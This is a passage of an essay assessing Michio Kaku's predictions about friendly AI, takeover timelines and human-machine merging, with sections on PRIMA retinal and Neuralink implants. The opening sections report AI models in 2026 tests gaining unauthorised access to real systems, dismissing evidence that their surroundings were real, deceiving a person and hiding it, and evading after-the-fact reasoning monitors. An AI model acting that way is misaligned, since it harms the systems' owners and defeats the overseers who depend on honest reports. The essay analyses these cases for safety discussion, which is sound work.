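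These figures don't describe the models that OpenAI released, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. But they suggest that training for results doesn't by itself produce a desire to help, even in a model that often behaves helpfully. Kaku's robots are supposed to be benevolent even when nobody is checking, and a model that behaves well for a score has no reason to do so when its behavior isn't being scored.

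The evidence from finished models is more mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless, continuing with the task even when this could cause harm.

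None of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. Kaku's chip would therefore have detected no murderous thoughts in any of them. They resembled Omohundro's chess robot more than Kaku's rebellious monkey, although they were protecting a task rather than themselves. They were not always indifferent to people, either. One stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

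Anthropic also tested monitoring programs, similar to Kaku's chip, that are meant to detect dangerous behaviour. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they accepted the models' statements about their own beliefs. A chip that reads a robot's thoughts would likewise be useful only if those thoughts were honest and accurate.

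A separate incident was closer to what Kaku fears. According to Field, Christiano told the Toronto audience about a Claude agent that "ran into humans as an obstacle" during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent deceived the person in its way and tried to hide what it had done. It did this to complete an assigned challenge, and apparently not for any goal of its own.

Training can reduce these faults. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is judging its own products here, though it has also agreed to an outside investigation. It warns that the newer models may have behaved differently because they were in a simulation. Kaku's later emphasis on self-awareness is useful here, because a machine that can recognise a test can behave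 well for it, whether or not the machine is conscious.

### How much time there is to prepare

All of Kaku's safeguards depend on his premise that machines will improve slowly enough to leave ample time to prepare. Most of the Asilomar panel had also doubted that a sudden intelligence explosion would occur. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought one was possible because the main obstacle to AI might be software. If so, plenty of cheap hardware could already be available when someone solved the software problem, and the first AI able to do AI research could run quickly and in many copies. It might then improve faster than researchers and governments could develop safety measures. They did not claim to know when this would happen and recognised that each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

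Slow progress also helps only if the danger is visible early. The 2010 paper warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. The incidents of 2026 partly support Kaku here, because serious faults showed up in systems that people could still stop and study. But Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed faults this severe, and the models arrived far earlier than Kaku had predicted.

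Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longtime believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But in Toronto he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

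His estimates for the next year are lower. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence (an AI far above the human level in nearly every field) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, he thinks such a system would have roughly a three-in-ten chance of taking over within the year. These are one expert's judgements, but his reasoning directly challenges Kaku's premise. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, so even a century of gradual progress could include a few months in which nobody has time to react. He wants developers to stop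 training larger models until they have the means to slow down later.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they want resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central. In the earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as if it were a separate species. Kaku's ladder from insect to monkey treats AI this way, and it encourages people to look for safety within the robot itself.

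The main question is whether slow institutions would also slow down a dangerous AI. They delay uses that need approval, since a hospital or a bank takes years to change how it works. But an AI that breaks into a system doesn't need approval, and an organisation that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to fix its security. As an answer to Christiano, then, Kapoor and colleagues' argument for resilience is stronger than their argument about pace. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test systems would have prevented all four of its incidents, which supports having defences outside the model. It also concluded that Claude should behave well when those defences fail.

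## Merging with machines and the limits Kaku set on it

Kaku did not think friendly AI would be enough on its own. He expected people to enhance themselves as well, so that robots would not overtake them. But he predicted only a partial merger, in which people would accept devices that restore or modestly extend what their bodies can do, but would mostly refuse to give up their bodies.

The more sweeping forecasts in this part of the chapter come from people Kaku interviewed or read. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that by 2100 intelligent robots would be everywhere and people would be "part robot." Kurzweil expected people to merge completely with their technology, and Hans Moravec went further. Kaku describes these ideas so enthusiastically that readers can easily mistake them for his own.

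### From repaired senses to life as software

Kaku starts with medical devices that already existed. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Artificial retinas with 60 electrodes let some blind people make out rough shapes. A robotic hand sent signals back to the nerves of a man who had lost his own, so he could feel what he was gripping.

Similar hardware might extend a healthy body, for instance by letting people hear higher frequencies or see infrared light. Kaku also expected people to control robots by thought and send them to places too dangerous for humans. In 2009 Honda demonstrated a prototype that let a person wearing a sensor helmet make its Asimo robot raise a hand by imagining the movement.

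Moravec's proposal differs in kind because it replaces the brain. In Kaku's version, the patient lies beside a robot with an empty skull. A robotic surgeon copies a small cluster of neurons into transistors, connects the copy to the rest of the brain and discards the original cluster. It repeats this until the whole brain is inside the robot, and the patient stays conscious throughout. *Hans Moravec* (2009), a blog post, quotes Moravec's own description of the end of the operation: "Eventually your skull is empty". Kaku thought this would become possible only in the twenty-second century, which puts it outside his forecast.

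In the last stage, people give up bodies of any kind. A computer stores their personalities as software, and the personalities live together in a simulated world. Kaku points out that this world lasts only until somebody turns the computer off.

### The Cave Man Principle

Kaku expects people to stop well short of this, mainly because they reject technologies that conflict with desires inherited from their hunter-gatherer ancestors. He calls this the Cave Man Principle. He argues that the human brain has changed little in 100,000 years, so people still want to meet face to face and look good to their peers. Earlier in the book, he uses the principle to explain why computers had not led to the paperless office. It also implies that few people will want to look like a machine, and even fewer will want to become lines of code.

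The principle is better at predicting which enhancements people will want than how many. Healthy people already pay for cosmetic surgery because looking good is one of the old desires. Status is another, so an ambitious person might accept an implant if rivals had one. Appearance is also less of an obstacle to implants than it was in 2011, since the Neuralink implant is the size of a coin, sits in the skull and communicates wirelessly. Even life as software might satisfy the old desires if the simulation were good enough, but people would still have to be willing to enter it.

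### Retinal and brain implants in 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to the artificial retinas Kaku described is PRIMA, made by the American company Science Corporation. It treats geographic atrophy, a disease of old age that kills the light-sensing cells in the centre of the retina. A camera mounted on glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it in near-infrared light onto a two-millimetre chip under the retina. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving nerve cells.

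*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial in 38 people with an average age of 79. Everyone received the implant, and the researchers compared each person's sight before and after surgery. Of the 32 people they could test after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters, or two more lines, on an eye chart. The average gain was about 25 letters.

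Much of this depended on a zoom control. Without zoom, average acuity was 20/417, meaning patients had to stand 20 feet from something a normal eye can read at 417 feet. With zoom, the best result was 20/42. Most patients could read letters, numbers or words at home, but their answers to a questionnaire about everyday life showed no change. Holz and colleagues note that the trial was too small to detect one. Science Corporation helped fund the trial and analysed the data.

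Science Corp. (2026) announced in October that 14 of the 18 patients tested after three years could read at least 15 more letters than before surgery. That is 78% of the people tested but only 37% of those who had surgery. Patients who benefit may be more willing to return for tests, though at their age many of those who weren't tested may have died or become too frail.

Science Corp's PRIMA vision implant won European approval in July 2026, which allows sales in 30 countries. Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, reports that the company is seeking US approval through a route for devices that treat small groups of patients. According to 凤凰网's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company planned dozens of implants in 2026 and about 200 in 2027.

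This is real progress since 2011, but it is much slower than Moore's law. If the number of electrodes had doubled every 18 months from 60 in 2011, a retinal implant would have about 60,000 by 2026. PRIMA has 378, as it did in its first five patients, whose results date from 2020 according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces*. Manufacturers can easily make denser chips, but it is hard to get each pixel to stimulate only the cells next to it, and cheaper computing does little to help with that.

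Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by then, but had not disclosed the new trial's size or length.

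The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down, and before the implant he used a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. About 85% of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to recover the lost performance.

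Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials of controlling a computer or robotic arm and of decoding words from thought, as well as a planned trial on restoring sight. The second participant has used a robotic arm to write on a whiteboard, so thought-controlled robots exist in a modest form. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a 256-electrode implant had let a man with ALS communicate at around 32 words a minute, with about 97% of words correct.

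### Stock's two tests

Kaku cites two conditions from the biophysicist Gregory Stock that a brain link would have to meet before people accepted it. The benefit must be unavailable by any noninvasive method, and it must be worth the surgery. The same conditions apply equally to a chip in the eye.

PRIMA probably passes the first one. Holz and colleagues put the typical gain from magnifiers and implantable telescopes at about 12 letters, half of PRIMA's average. Those aids enlarge the image so that it reaches healthy retina around the damaged patch, whereas PRIMA restores some sight inside the patch. But the size of PRIMA's advantage is uncertain, because the trial had no group using magnifiers and PRIMA's own zoom also magnifies the image.

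The second test is closer. The surgery caused 26 serious adverse events in 19 of the 38 patients, although most were mild or moderate and soon resolved. Average natural vision in the treated eye did not get worse. Someone who badly wants to read again may well find the surgery worth these risks. Patients also depend on the manufacturer for as long as they have the implant. Second Sight, which made the 60-electrode Argus II, stopped producing it in 2019 and left its users without reliable support.

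A Neuralink implant that let a healthy office worker use an AI system would fail the first test, because the worker can already talk to the system through a phone, much faster than 32 words a minute. It would therefore fail the second test too, because it would offer almost no benefit to justify opening the skull. Arbaugh's choice was different because his alternative was the mouth stick. Infrared vision fails in the same way as the office worker's implant, because anyone who wants it can wear goggles.

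Today, people with serious disabilities volunteer for brain surgery, while healthy people use AI through a screen. Stock's tests explain this pattern better than the Cave Man Principle does, and ancient desires may have little to do with it.

The pattern is also a problem for Kurzweil's timetable. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life within a decade much as smartphones do, and that in the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud. If he means implants, the number of users would have to double roughly every four months to grow from about 30 to a billion by 2034. Noninvasive headsets could spread faster, but they pick up much weaker and less precise signals. Progress in machines has come much closer to Kurzweil's forecasts than progress in merging with them.

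### Would merging keep humans in control?

On television in 2010, Kaku was much keener on merging. In "A.I. Uprising", an episode of his series *Sci Fi Science*, he proposed that people respond to a machine takeover by merging with the machines. The slogan "Embrace the machine", from the review that the Foresight Institute quotes, fits that programme better than it fits the book.

Kaku later described merging as a last resort. In Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots*, he imagines robots "centuries from now" that can evade even the best fail-safe, and says, "At that point, I think we should merge with them." That would be too late, because robots that had escaped human control would have no need to agree to a merger. People would have to merge while they could still set the terms.

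Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, has argued for merging with machines early. He thinks even a benign superintelligence would leave people behind, partly because they communicate with computers slowly, through their fingers or speech. He argues that a fast link would make AI an extension of the person using it, and that if many people had one, no single machine or company would hold all the power. Vance describes the idea as common in Silicon Valley in *The Merge*.

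OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related case in a 2017 essay also called "The Merge". He reasoned that two species are likely to conflict if both want something only one can have, so it would be safest for humans and AI to be on one team. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones and social media were shaping what people did and felt. That example is not very reassuring, because it describes people losing some control to their devices.

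In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined five possible paths to a superintelligence. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, he considered brain–computer interfaces unlikely to lead there. He argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, at far less risk. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so the slow step is making sense of the information.

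Musk is more concerned about output than input, and a faster link might save some time there. But someone supervising an AI system spends most of their time understanding what it has done and deciding whether to allow it, and an implant that transmits decisions faster doesn't help much with either.

If engineers could nevertheless build a close link, the machine part would keep improving while the biological part stayed much the same. Kurzweil says that the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, a machine part that started out as powerful as the brain would be about 180 times as powerful after ten years, and the brain would be doing around half a percent of the thinking. Kurzweil welcomes this, and expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

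A small part can still direct a large one. Musk gives the example of the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, which he thinks the much more intelligent cortex mostly serves. If so, an AI layer might serve both. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in animals that needed both to survive. Developers train an AI model separately, and they cannot yet reliably give it the goals they intend. Connecting such a model to a brain would not correct its goals, and would give it a new way to influence the person. Merging therefore still requires solving alignment.

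Merging with machines may also come too late if an AI takeover is as close as Christiano fears. Even if he is wrong by a decade or two, merging could still lag behind AI, because companies can copy a new model to thousands of computers in a day, while surgeons have to operate on people one at a time.

### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raised a different objection in *Artificial You* (2019), arguing that even a merger that worked perfectly might produce a superhuman successor rather than a superhuman version of the same person. Many enthusiasts believe that a person is a pattern of information, which can move from neurons to chips. Schneider replied that a radical enhancement changes the pattern, so by that theory the original person might cease to exist.

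Copying makes the difficulty clearer. If a machine scanned someone's brain without harming it and ran the copy on a computer, there would be two conscious beings, or at least two that claimed to be conscious. The original would have no reason to accept death just because the copy was doing well. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, Kurzweil compares a mind to an image file, which looks the same on a floppy disk or a USB drive. The comparison supports the claim that a copy could be conscious, but since two copies of a file are still two files, it doesn't show whether the original would survive in the copy.

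Moravec's operation never produces two complete people at once. The surgeon replaces each cluster while the rest of the brain keeps working, so there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies. This is the strongest argument that a person could survive a full merger, especially since the body already replaces much of its own material over a lifetime. But the patient's report of staying conscious would be weak evidence, as a language model's is, because an exact copy would give the same report whether or not it was conscious. Schneider proposed replacing small parts of a living person's brain with chips and checking whether any experience disappeared, which might at least reveal a failure before the operation had gone too far.

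Kaku's partial merger mostly escapes her objection, since nobody thinks a retinal chip turns its owner into someone else. Such limited changes also offer little protection from a superintelligence, because a person with better eyes and a thought-controlled robot still thinks with a human brain. Kaku expected people to refuse the changes that might let them keep up with the machines.
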